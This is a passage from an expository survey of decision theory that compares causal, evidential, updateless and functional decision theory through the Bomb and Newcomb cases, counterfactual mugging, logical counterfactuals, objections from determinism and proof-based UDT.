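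CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. To compare policies, suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. An agent that would take Left then finds a real bomb there with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise takes an empty box for free. An agent that would take Right almost always pays $100. The policy of taking Left therefore has the higher expected utility unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 × 10²⁴, or 10²⁶ dollars. An updateless agent that values its life at less than that takes Left even after seeing the bomb there.

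MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any plausible theory must respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act that brings the most utility. He notes that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same objection, even if no one is ever completely certain.

Supporters of evaluating policies reply that the example starts from its least probable outcome. Of all the agents who would take Left, one in a trillion trillion burns and the rest save $100. On this view, the unlucky agent is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet foolish. They also hold that a decision problem is incomplete until it specifies how agents come to face it, because otherwise there is no way to work out how well a policy does on average. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion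 About Newcomblike Problems*, a reply from August 2025, stresses that the agent and the predictor are computing the same function, so the agent should not treat the prediction as independent of its choice. This explains why agents who would take Left hardly ever see a real bomb, but it is less helpful to an agent who does see one, because the predictor has already made a mistake in that agent's case.

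Guaranteed Payoffs also has drawbacks. Suppose a predictor bets $200 against an agent's $100 on a fair coin, and pays a winning agent only if she predicts that it would have paid after losing. Nobody can enforce the debt. An agent that pays its losses gains $50 per bet on average. Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying after a loss, so an agent that obeys it receives nothing. Similarly, a theory that satisfies the principle recommends taking Right in Bomb, but before the predictor has examined the agent, the same theory will usually rank taking Left higher. More generally, no theory can both satisfy the principle in every case and always recommend itself.

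MacAskill would give up self-recommendation. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which act is right, from a decision procedure, a method for deciding. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but "don't bring your queen out too early" is better guidance during play. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend building agents that would take Left and still hold that taking Left is a mistake. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, similarly holds that taking both boxes is rational in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even though agents who take one usually end up richer.

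*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make taking Left easier to accept by describing it as cooperation with one's past self. It changes neither the ordinary theory of choice nor the recommendations. The choice of description matters little to someone writing a program, who must still decide whether the program takes Left.

### CDT for an agent that may be a simulation

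An agent can get much of the benefit of policies while still evaluating acts causally. A CDT agent that suspects it is the predictor's simulation may do what the best policy requires, as with the patch in Retro Blackmail. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this works in general.

Suppose that an agent facing Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.5 that it is the simulation, and cares about the real agent's money either way. If it is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

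0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With these payoffs, any credence above 1/1001 that it is simulated is enough for a CDT agent to take one box.

How the agent divides its credence matters more when the stakes are closer. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin. On heads she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails she simulates the agent and bases her prediction on what it does, so she is right 75% of the time. The agent decides once after heads and twice after tails, once in the simulation and once in reality. "Halfers" assign 1/2 to each result of the toss, and so 1/4 to being simulated. "Thirders" give equal credence to each of the three places where the agent might be, and so 1/3 to being simulated.

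Suppose the opaque box may hold $2,500 instead of a million, and the other box still holds $1,000. A policy of one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, and a policy of two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. The causal advantage of one-boxing is:

Halfer: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

Thirder: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $167

The halfer takes both boxes, while the thirder takes one, as the best policy requires. Thirding agrees with the best policy because it weights each place by how often the agent expects to be there, so the causal effects at all the places add up to the effect of changing the policy. The agent makes 1.5 decisions on average, so the thirder's gain of $167 per decision comes to $250, the difference between the two policies.

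Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved that if every dependence on the agent runs through exact copies, the best policy is always ratifiable for a CDT agent that thirds. Cooper and colleagues extend this to parts of the world that depend on the agent in other ways. Their results concern how the other party's behaviour varies with the probabilities in the agent's policy:

- If the relation is a polynomial that can be written with non-negative coefficients, a model with finitely many simulations reproduces it exactly, and the best policy is ratifiable in that model.
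- If it is continuous, a series of such models approximates it, and their best policies converge on best policies of the original problem.
- If it is differentiable, the agent can use credences that match the relation close to its own policy, and the best policy is again ratifiable.

None of these results covers a predictor who fills the box only for agents at least 90% likely to one-box, because her threshold is sharp. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable way of assigning credences makes CDT agree with the best policy. They also assume that the agent can randomize and that, once the policies are fixed, actions at different times are independent.

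An agent won't necessarily adopt the best policy even if it is ratifiable. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that each time Theodora will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³, as she would if she ran three simulations of Dorothea for each decision and followed the majority five times out of six. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has a credence of 1/7 in being real.

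Three policies are ratifiable for her: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, these policies are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, respectively. The third is the best of all her policies, and the second is the worst.

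In Bomb, too, an agent can be content with whichever policy it already has, if the simulation also sees a bomb and the agent cares only about the real person. An agent that is sure it takes Right thinks it is as likely to be real as simulated, so it pays the $100 to avoid a one-half chance of killing the real person. An agent that is sure it takes Left thinks a bomb it sees is almost certainly simulated, so it takes Left to keep the real box empty.

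The approach must also account for predictors who don't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with anything bound to act as the agent does, including a prediction in someone's mind. A causal decision theorist could reasonably object that this belief has little support apart from the good advice it leads to.

### Which prior, and how much to learn

An updateless agent never changes the probabilities it uses to rank policies, so it never corrects a mistake in its prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates this with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega then asks for $100 endlessly. If heads would have brought a matching series of rewards, an agent following UDT pays every time and keeps spending money for the benefit of a world that does not exist.

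Demski's more serious example is "lizard worlds", universes where powerful lizards reward agents for following an ordinary updating policy everywhere else. A sufficiently broad prior gives these universes some probability. An updating agent can disregard them once it sees no lizards, but an updateless agent must always weigh the lizards' rewards. In the discussion of the essay, Dai objected that any Bayesian might have a high prior in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples, and that a reasonable prior would solve both problems. Demski replied that UDT has the lizard problem in addition to the apple problem, and that an updating agent has ways of dealing with strange hypotheses that UDT lacks.

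The point matters to anyone designing an artificial agent whose beliefs should start from people's own. Suppose the designers have narrowed the right prior down to two candidates and can't tell which better represents their beliefs, but the agent will later be able to work it out. Demski argues that the agent should then switch to the right one. An agent that permanently gives each a weight of one half might take an action that is catastrophic under the correct prior because its expected value under the other is high enough.

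Open-minded updatelessness aims to allow some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence, according to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited by Demski in May 2026). The idea goes back to 2023, when Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, considered agents that have failed to conceive of some possibilities. An early artificial agent under pressure to commit before its rivals might adopt a policy and only later think of something that would have changed its mind. They propose that the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities and reassess its plan by the revised prior, while still not updating on ordinary evidence such as how a coin landed.

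Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a more definite rule, based on John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. The designer divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the agent updates and acts in the ordinary way. Otherwise it follows the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. No hypothesis does worse than it would under the fallback, so the agent won't sacrifice the real world for the lizards.

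The agent's choice now depends heavily on how outcomes are divided into hypotheses, as it did before on the prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in Nesov's problem, paying produces a gain of $10,000 under heads and a loss of $100 under tails. The loss under tails rules out paying, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both results, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 and the agent pays. In the symmetric variant, paying produces a gain of $9,900 under both heads and tails, so the agent pays under either division. A comment on *Geometric UDT* raises another difficulty for cases where two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the only policies that avoid a loss under both give each a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then also zero, and the rule cannot favor a policy that would produce gains under all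 the other hypotheses.

One participant in the discussion of Demski's 2024 essay doubts that any general rule can succeed, because someone could always have arranged to punish an agent for updating, but an agent that doesn't update may be stuck with a bad prior. Demski accepts that an agent can't get the benefits of both updating and not updating in a single decision, but thinks it could accept some of a long series of muggings and refuse the rest.

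It is also uncertain whether an updateless agent would keep its own theory, and in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that it would. One commenter argued that an evidential version of UDT probably would not, because the agent's decision now and its successor's decision later may correlate with different things. For example, a person who programs an artificial agent to take some action decides much as other people do. If the agent makes the same choice for itself a thousand years later, with vastly more computation, its decision may instead resemble those of other advanced machines. The person would then not want the agent to act on correlations that the person's own decision lacks.

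Demski thought that a proof would have to rule out this difference by assuming that the environment responds only to an agent's policy, not to how or when the agent arrived at it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched conditions under which several versions of updateless decision theory preserve themselves.

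## Specifying what would happen if the agent chose differently

Whether an agent ranks acts or policies, it has to work out what each option would lead to. Suppose the deterministic program that plays against its exact copy is coded to return "defect". Given that code and its input, it can no more return "cooperate" than 2 + 2 can equal 5. Yet to choose well, it must compare the result of defecting with what would have happened if it had cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein start from this puzzle in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The procedure will only ever output one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it output another.

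A chess program can consider hundreds of moves it will never make because the rules of chess define the position after any legal move, without reference to the program. Specifying what would happen if an agent chose differently becomes a serious problem when the world it is reasoning about contains the agent itself, along with its copies and predictors.

### Conditioning on an act that will not happen

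In an accurate enough description of a deterministic world, every act except the one the agent will perform has probability zero. EDT's formula divides by the probability of the act, so it leaves the value of the other acts undefined. An EDT agent that is certain it will take $1 can't consider taking $100 instead. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with observing that such extreme credences can make an EDT agent do anything, whatever else it knows.

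The obvious repair is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares test this with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent and reverse its choice. An agent that learns this has happened must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose the agent is sure that it will decide on the $1. In that case it takes the $100 only if a ray strikes, so conditional on taking the $100 it ends up with $100 − $1,000 = −$900. The $1 looks better, so the agent takes it. The agent is right both that it will decide on the $1 and that it loses money whenever it takes the $100.

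A defender of EDT can point out how extreme the starting belief has to be. Let ε be the chance of a ray and *q* the agent's credence that it will decide on the $100. Then

P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − *q*)ε / ((1 − *q*)ε + *q*(1 − ε))

If ε is one in a million and *q* is only one in a thousand, this probability is about 0.001, and taking the $100 is worth about $99. So the agent chooses badly only if it starts out almost certain that it will. But EDT allows that belief, and acting on it makes it true. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the division by zero is a symptom of a problem with using conditional probability, which carries information about what could cause the act, such as a cosmic ray, that is irrelevant to what the act would achieve.

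### Finding the act in a physical model

CDT avoids both difficulties because the agent doesn't need to ask how it could have come to take the $100, and the formula never divides by the probability of the act. But an intervention requires a single variable that represents the act, and a detailed physical description doesn't provide one.

The answer can depend on which variable the modeller treats as the act. Suppose a controller can send a rough answer immediately or run a long calculation that gives a better answer but overheats the processor. If the act is the signal on the output wire, an intervention sets the wire to the better answer without running the calculation that would have produced it. The processor stays cool in this hypothetical, so the long calculation seems to have no downside. If the act is instead a larger variable, "run the long calculation", CDT counts the heat because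 the modeller, already knowing that heat mattered, drew an arrow from that variable to the temperature.

An agent spread over several machines raises a similar question. Suppose three servers run the same program and the majority controls a valve. Changing one server's vote has no effect when the other two agree, while changing all three moves the valve. The physical causes are the same under both descriptions, so they don't determine whether the agent is one server or all three. Soares and Fallenstein accept that treating the act as a single node may be a good shortcut for practical programs, but they doubt that it can define the best action.

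CDT also needs to be told what stays the same when the act changes. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, makes this input explicit by writing the value of an act as a product of three things:

V(*a*) = credences × would(*a*) × desirabilities

The middle term is a table that gives, for every way the world might be, the probabilities of the worlds that would result if the agent did *a*. Versions of CDT differ in how they fill in this table, which can matter even in simple cases. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and a reliable oracle who can see the future has announced tails. If the table uses the coin's chances, betting is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, whatever the oracle has said. Gallow's remedy is to require that any fact causally independent of the choice keep its truth value under every supposition about the choice. The coin then still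 lands tails if the agent bets, so betting is worth −$50.

### When the past and the laws settle the choice

*Decision-making under determinism*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes a logical problem for Gallow's rule in a deterministic world, even though the rule sounds like a plain statement of what CDT was meant to do. The agent can't influence the distant past or the laws of nature, but together they entail what it will do, so it can't hold both fixed while varying its choice.

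Arif Ahmed based a series of objections to CDT on this obstacle. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain of determinism and must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P concerns the past, so CDT assigns it the same probability *p* whichever bet Suzie takes. Bet 1 is then worth 11*p* − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11*p* − 10, which makes Bet 1 better by $9 for every value of *p*. Yet Suzie knows beforehand that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. The arithmetic has the same form as in the game against a copy, with the past replacing the copy.

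The companion case concerns the laws. A physicist is 99% confident of a deterministic theory L, cares only about speaking the truth, and has to say whether L is true. On the standard account of counterfactuals, which comes from David Lewis, if a person had acted differently in a deterministic world, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, and a small violation of the laws would then have made the difference. Philosophers call the violation a miracle. This has an odd consequence for the physicist:

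- If L is true and she says yes, she is right. But if she had said no, there would have been a miracle, L would have been false, and she would have been right then too.
- If L is true and she says no, she is wrong. If she had said yes, there would again have been a miracle, and she would have been wrong then too.
- If L is false, saying no is right, and saying yes would normally have been wrong.

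So CDT never ranks "yes" above "no", and it ranks "no" higher if she has any real doubt about L. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga describes the resulting conflict for people who share his sympathies. They want to say "yes" to a theory they believe and to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but many existing decision theories don't allow them to do both.

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow uses a pair of bets to show that replacing the miracle with a different past only moves the problem. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens.

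| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is certain to pay $10 and Bet B is certain to pay $1, but both would pay differently if a miracle occurred. If choosing differently would have taken a miracle, an agent that takes A must think that B would have paid $11, and an agent that takes B must think that A would have paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends B in either case. It gives the same bad advice if choosing differently would instead have required different initial conditions for the universe and the payoffs depend on those conditions. If nothing would have been different had the agent chosen differently, every option has the same value.

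### What philosophers propose to hold fixed

Gallow keeps both intuitions, that there would have been no miracle and that the initial conditions would have been the same. He treats a different choice as an intervention on a system of equations that represents which variables influence which. In this system, the bet does not influence the laws or the initial conditions, so neither changes, and CDT recommends Bet A.

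Gallow has to give up the familiar logical principle that if two things would both have been the case, so would anything they jointly entail. Lawful behaviour and unchanged initial conditions jointly entail that the agent makes its actual choice, so the principle would rule out both holding if the agent had chosen differently. He also says that writing down a model in which a counterfactual holds doesn't prove the counterfactual true, since anyone can write a model in which cutting one's toenails decides an election. A correct model has to match the influences in the world, and much of his theory concerns what that requires. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, remains unconvinced.

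Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept the standard counterfactuals but hold that some of them are irrelevant to deliberation. In their main example, Simone may bet on a proposition H about the past, to which she assigns credence 0.99. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she will not bet. Under CDT, the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, although if she does bet, H is false and she loses $10.

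Their Selective Causal Decision Theory adds two steps before the usual calculation. For each act, the agent first sets aside the states in which performing it would require breaking the laws. It then rescales its credences over the remaining states to add up to 1. Simone sets aside the state in which H is true and she bets, so betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth 0. The same steps leave Suzie with −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know which outcomes would break a law, so it sets nothing aside and takes both boxes.

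This rule may exclude more outcomes than a causal decision theorist would like. Two identical deterministic machines in identical states can't act differently unless the laws of nature are broken. If the agent in the copy game is certain that it and the other player are such machines, it should apparently set aside both outcomes in which the players act differently. The remaining outcomes are worth 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

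Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, changes CDT's central idea. He first argues that a rational agent doesn't simply look for the act with the best effects. Suppose pressing either of two buttons will improve the world, and Mary is certain to press hers shortly after your chance to press yours has gone. If you press first, you cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press, because it would have happened anyway. Kment thinks an act should be judged by how good an outcome goes with it, given all the facts the decision doesn't affect.

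One such fact for Suzie is that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. Determinism and the laws guarantee this, and she can't alter it. Holding it fixed gives −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. Generalizing from this, Kment concludes that an agent should use EDT assuming that unaffected facts determine its act, use CDT assuming that they don't, and average the results, weighted by its credence in each assumption.

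Kment's rule gives all the weight to EDT when a program is certain of determinism. EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and Kment accepts this result and restricts the dominance argument accordingly. But if the program also knows its own output, it again has to condition on an act of probability zero, so Kment's rule determines which theory the program should follow but not how to apply it.

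Other causal decision theorists think CDT needs less repair, or none. According to Gallow, James Joyce denies that such bets are genuine decisions, and Cian Dorr thinks the situations are too outlandish for anyone's intuitions about them to count for much. Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition about the laws but not the one about the past. He doubts that a proposition about what the past causes the agent to do now is outside the agent's control, since its truth depends partly on what the agent does. Fusco answers Elga by appealing to decision dependence and treating the laws as a kind of predictor. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, proposes making CDT depend on context. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* traces the problem to the standard treatment of counterfactuals and suggests adding impossible worlds to it as one remedy.

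This debate concerns laws of physics, which could have been different. A program's output, however, follows mathematically from its code, so supposing that the same code gave a different output means supposing something logically impossible. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky think a decision theory should reason explicitly about that supposition.

### Intervening on the algorithm

Dai and Yudkowsky independently proposed intervening on the output of the agent's algorithm instead of on its physical act. A claim about what would be true if a fixed program had a different output is a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible. Functional decision theory (FDT), the version of the proposal that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, uses such claims to rank options.

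An agent that follows FDT has a world-model with variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One of them might be the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Another is the output of the agent's own decision function on its present inputs. Write P for the agent's probability distribution, G for its graph, *x* for its observations and U for utility. The two theories then choose the act *a* that maximizes:

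CDT: E(U | do(act = *a*), *x*)

FDT: E(U | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

The second formula defines FDT in terms of itself. This is harmless because a program can contain a name for its own output without having computed that output, and a standard theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that refer to their own code.

In the copy game, the graph for FDT puts the program above both players' acts:

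own act ← output of the shared program → copy's act

Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1. The agent therefore cooperates purely to get more for itself. In Newcomb's problem, the output influences both the act and the prediction, so FDT gives the two options the same values as EDT does, and an FDT agent takes one box.

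Unlike EDT, FDT does not preserve every correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a predictor to a second calculator. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, so someone who sees one answer can infer the other. If both happen to be pink, buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer is like the shared colour, so an FDT agent ignores it and smokes. In the cosmic-ray problem, the agent supposes that its function returns "take the $100", keeps the chance of a ray the same, and takes the money.

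A CDT agent conditions on what it observes, while an FDT agent uses the observation to select which output of its decision function to vary. When an FDT agent sees a full transparent box, it considers what would follow if its function returned "take both" on seeing a full box. The box would probably have been empty, so the agent takes only that box.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT also supposes impossible things, without acknowledging it. A CDT agent that has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor concludes that it would have left with nothing if it had taken only one. In that scenario, the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. A causal decision theorist can reply that the hypothetical is only a device for isolating what the act contributes. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe their own hypotheticals as devices, like notes on scratch paper that needn't describe any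 real possibility. Each side therefore needs a reason to prefer its own device beyond the strangeness of the other side's scenario.

### An opponent that matches 80% of the time

Soares and Fallenstein show how much the graph must contain by changing the opponent. It now does the same as the agent with probability 0.8 and the opposite otherwise. The graph they want has an additional variable X, which settles whether the opponent matches or reverses:

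own act ← output of the program → opponent's act ← X

With the same payoffs as before, an intervention on the program's output gives:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

So the agent should cooperate. A procedure that builds its graph by searching the environment for exact copies of the agent's program would miss this opponent, because the opponent's code is different. It would leave out the arrow from the program to the opponent's act and calculate, as CDT does, that defecting is better by 1.

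The figure of 80% doesn't settle whether the arrow belongs there. The opponent might run the agent's program and then reverse the answer one time in five, or it might be a person with a rough mental model of the agent. Or the two players might share a temperament that inclines both to the same choice, as the lesion inclines people to smoke. The record of matches would be the same in all three cases, and EDT would recommend the same choice. FDT's recommendation depends on why the choices match. An FDT agent cooperates if the opponent's act depends on what the agent's program outputs, and defects if the match comes only from the shared temperament.

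A randomized trial can test whether one thing causes another, but nobody can randomize the output of a fixed program, because a program with a different output is a different program. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in 2017 that Judea Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but that nobody had done the same for the wider kind of dependence that functional decision theory uses. They called this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

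### Which processes run the same algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein identify two obstacles to building such a graph automatically. The first is recognizing an algorithm in the physical process that carries it out. The opponent's program may be written in another programming language, or its author may have disguised it. No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same outputs.

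In his critique of FDT, MacAskill goes further and denies that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not. Whether it runs the same algorithm as the ordinary one seems to depend on what the sign means to its users, and nothing inside the machine settles that. A defender of FDT can answer that the agent only needs to predict how the other process would behave if the agent's output were different, and that a known reversal of signs does not prevent this. The opponent that sometimes reverses the agent's choice is a case of that kind. But this answer relies on already knowing how a change in one output affects another, and working that out is the second obstacle.

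If the agent's output were different, a program that refers directly to it would clearly change too. It is much less clear what would happen to a program that resembles the agent's without mentioning it, or to another agent that acts on an inaccurate model of the first. Soares and Fallenstein say they lack an account of how "changing" one logical fact can "affect" another. People can easily describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, and the description would still seem right to someone who had proved that P does not equal NP. But in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so if P does not equal NP, no consequence of assuming that it does is more correct than any other.

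### Schwarz's objections and the available replies

Schwarz, who reviewed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, raises this difficulty in three ways in *On Functional Decision Theory*. First, mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and accepting whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT treats impossible suppositions the same way, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

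Schwarz's second worry is that supposing a different output violates the ordinary laws of probability. While supposing it, the agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic entails the actual output, so the agent is certain of some premises without being certain of what they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that James Joyce's theorem, which derives expected utility maximization from constraints on preference, applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

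His remaining worry is that a function has outputs for many inputs, and it is unclear which others would change if one did. A program might use the same few lines of code to defect in the copy game and to take an umbrella when rain is likely. If it had cooperated, those lines might have been different, and it might have left the umbrella at home. If the umbrella decision does change too, the program might cooperate because of what that would imply about umbrellas.

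Such connections might even link a man's decision to his father's. Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having them, while a follower of CDT with the same father remains childless and is better off. Supporters of FDT can say that the man resembles the agent in front of a full transparent box, who is there only because of what the function returns. Schwarz also rejects FDT's advice in the transparent box case.

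One reply from Yudkowsky and Soares is that mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows from an unproved conjecture and from its negation, although one of the two is probably contradictory. This shows that people can reason under uncertainty about mathematics, but a program that has already worked out its own output is no longer uncertain about it. Another reply is that FDT only needs answers to narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction would change, rather than a general theory of impossible suppositions. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and what follows from it. That makes it plausible that good heuristics exist, but nobody has stated them, so a designer can't use them to write a definition.

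They would have liked an operator true(φ) that revises the agent's probabilities to represent a false mathematical statement φ as true, but they say they don't know how to define one. Their most substantial reply is therefore FDT's formula, which takes a graph as an input, just as CDT's does. This answers Schwarz's worry about coherence within the graph, because an intervention always produces an ordinary probability distribution over the graph's variables, provided that "the program's output" is one of them and the axioms that entail its value are not.

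How well the graph addresses his other worries depends on the person who draws it, who must decide by hand that the umbrella variable is not downstream of the cooperation variable. Expectations calculated from such a graph can also differ from the agent's conditional expectations, which may leave the agent vulnerable to the bookmaker's pair of contracts. CDT has the same weakness wherever someone must choose which node represents the act, but experiments can at least test its other arrows.

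### Suppositions that are merely false

Schwarz questions whether the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses *a* in this problem, which is an ordinary supposition about the world because some possible agents do choose *a*.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They argue that this doesn't avoid the original problem, because the predictor predicts the function that the agent really uses. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent must still imagine that everyone who models its real function gets the other function's answers.

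Their argument is strongest when the predictor works from mathematics alone. If the predictor examined the agent, the agent's disposition caused the prediction, and an ordinary causal graph already contains the arrow. Wolfgang Spohn, whose work of 2012 Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT, uses this to defend one-boxing within causal decision theory. His reflexive models include a variable for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that produce the act:

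prediction ← decision situation → act

Standard CDT removes the causal arrow into the act. In Spohn's model, the agent evaluates its options at the decision situation, which causes both the act and the prediction, so one-boxing has the higher causal expected utility. Every arrow in the model is causal, and the agent never supposes anything impossible. A typical defender of two-boxing will object that an agent standing in front of the boxes can no longer influence the state the predictor examined, because that state is in the past.

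Spohn's approach and FDT recommend different acts when the players have no common cause. Suppose two civilizations on opposite sides of the universe independently write the same program, and the two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a causal model, the players share no causes, so changing one player's decision situation does not affect the other's act, and Spohn's agent defects. An FDT agent cooperates, because it supposes a different output for the function that both programs compute. A designer who thinks the agent should cooperate in this case needs logical counterfactuals or EDT, but one who expects the agent to face only copies made from it, or predictors that have examined it, may not need logical counterfactuals.

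### Agents and counterfactuals in structural equations

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives exact definitions for the causal side of this comparison. He is a statistician, and he complains that decision theorists draw causal diagrams without saying what the diagrams mean mathematically. His models consist of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes and an error term that stands for everything the model leaves out. For a case where a lesion influences both smoking and cancer, the equations are:

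lesion = *f*₁(ε₁)

smoking = *f*₂(lesion, ε₂)

cancer = *f*₃(lesion, smoking, ε₃)

utility = *f*₄(smoking, cancer, ε₄)

By definition, an agent is one set of values for the error terms. Those values fix everything that happens to the agent, including its choice. A population of agents is a probability distribution over the error terms.

We define what would have happened if this agent had smoked by deleting the equation for smoking, replacing the smoking variable with "smokes" in the other equations, keeping the agent's error terms, and solving. The lesion stays the same, but cancer and utility may change. So a deterministic agent has a definite counterfactual utility for an act it was never going to perform.

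Sjölander also separates what the agent believes from what is true. A variable M represents the agent's subjective model of the world, and a variable D represents the agent's decision theory. EDT and CDT become rules that take M as input and determine the act. Under both rules, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to M. An EDT agent calculates this utility among agents who perform the act, while a CDT agent calculates what it would be if an intervention made every agent perform the act.

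Probability zero is not a problem for EDT here if the population is varied, because some agents smoke and others don't. With correct models, however, all EDT agents choose the same act. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would perform the other act, and the average among those who did would again be undefined. Sjölander notes a hint of circularity and answers that the agent's model exists before the act and helps to cause it. This explains where the choice comes from, but the average is still undefined.

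In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory D to the prediction, but none from the act to the prediction. An intervention on D can therefore change both the act and the prediction, as an intervention on the decision situation does in Spohn's model. Sjölander uses these interventions to compare how well theories perform, but his agents don't use them to choose, so a CDT agent in his model still takes both boxes.

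The modeller supplies the equations, the variable that counts as the act, and the arrow from D to the prediction. Sjölander defends that arrow as the natural reading of the story, since a predictor might detect eye movements or neural activity that the agent's decision theory affects. He assumes that agents act independently of one another, which excludes the game against a copy. Given a finished model, his definitions determine what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently, but a program given only a raw description of its environment still has to find the model.

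## Computing consequences by searching for proofs

A modeller can write an environment, including the agent, as a single program. Logic then determines what follows from each output the agent might give. An agent that could find those consequences by proof would not need anyone to draw a graph or mark a variable as its act. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a method, proof-based UDT, which builds on a model by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev.

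### The algorithm

The method works with two programs. A() is the agent's program, and it outputs an act. E() is the environment's program, which runs A() somewhere inside it and outputs an outcome. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs because numbers can encode a program's code and every step of its run. There are finitely many acts and outcomes, and the method goes through them as follows:

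1. Sort the outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best.
2. For each act *a* in turn, ask whether PA proves "if A() = *a*, then E() = this outcome".
3. If it does, return *a* and stop.
4. If it does so for no act, move to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
5. If the outcomes run out, return the first act on the list.

To choose a policy, the method goes through a list of policies instead of acts.

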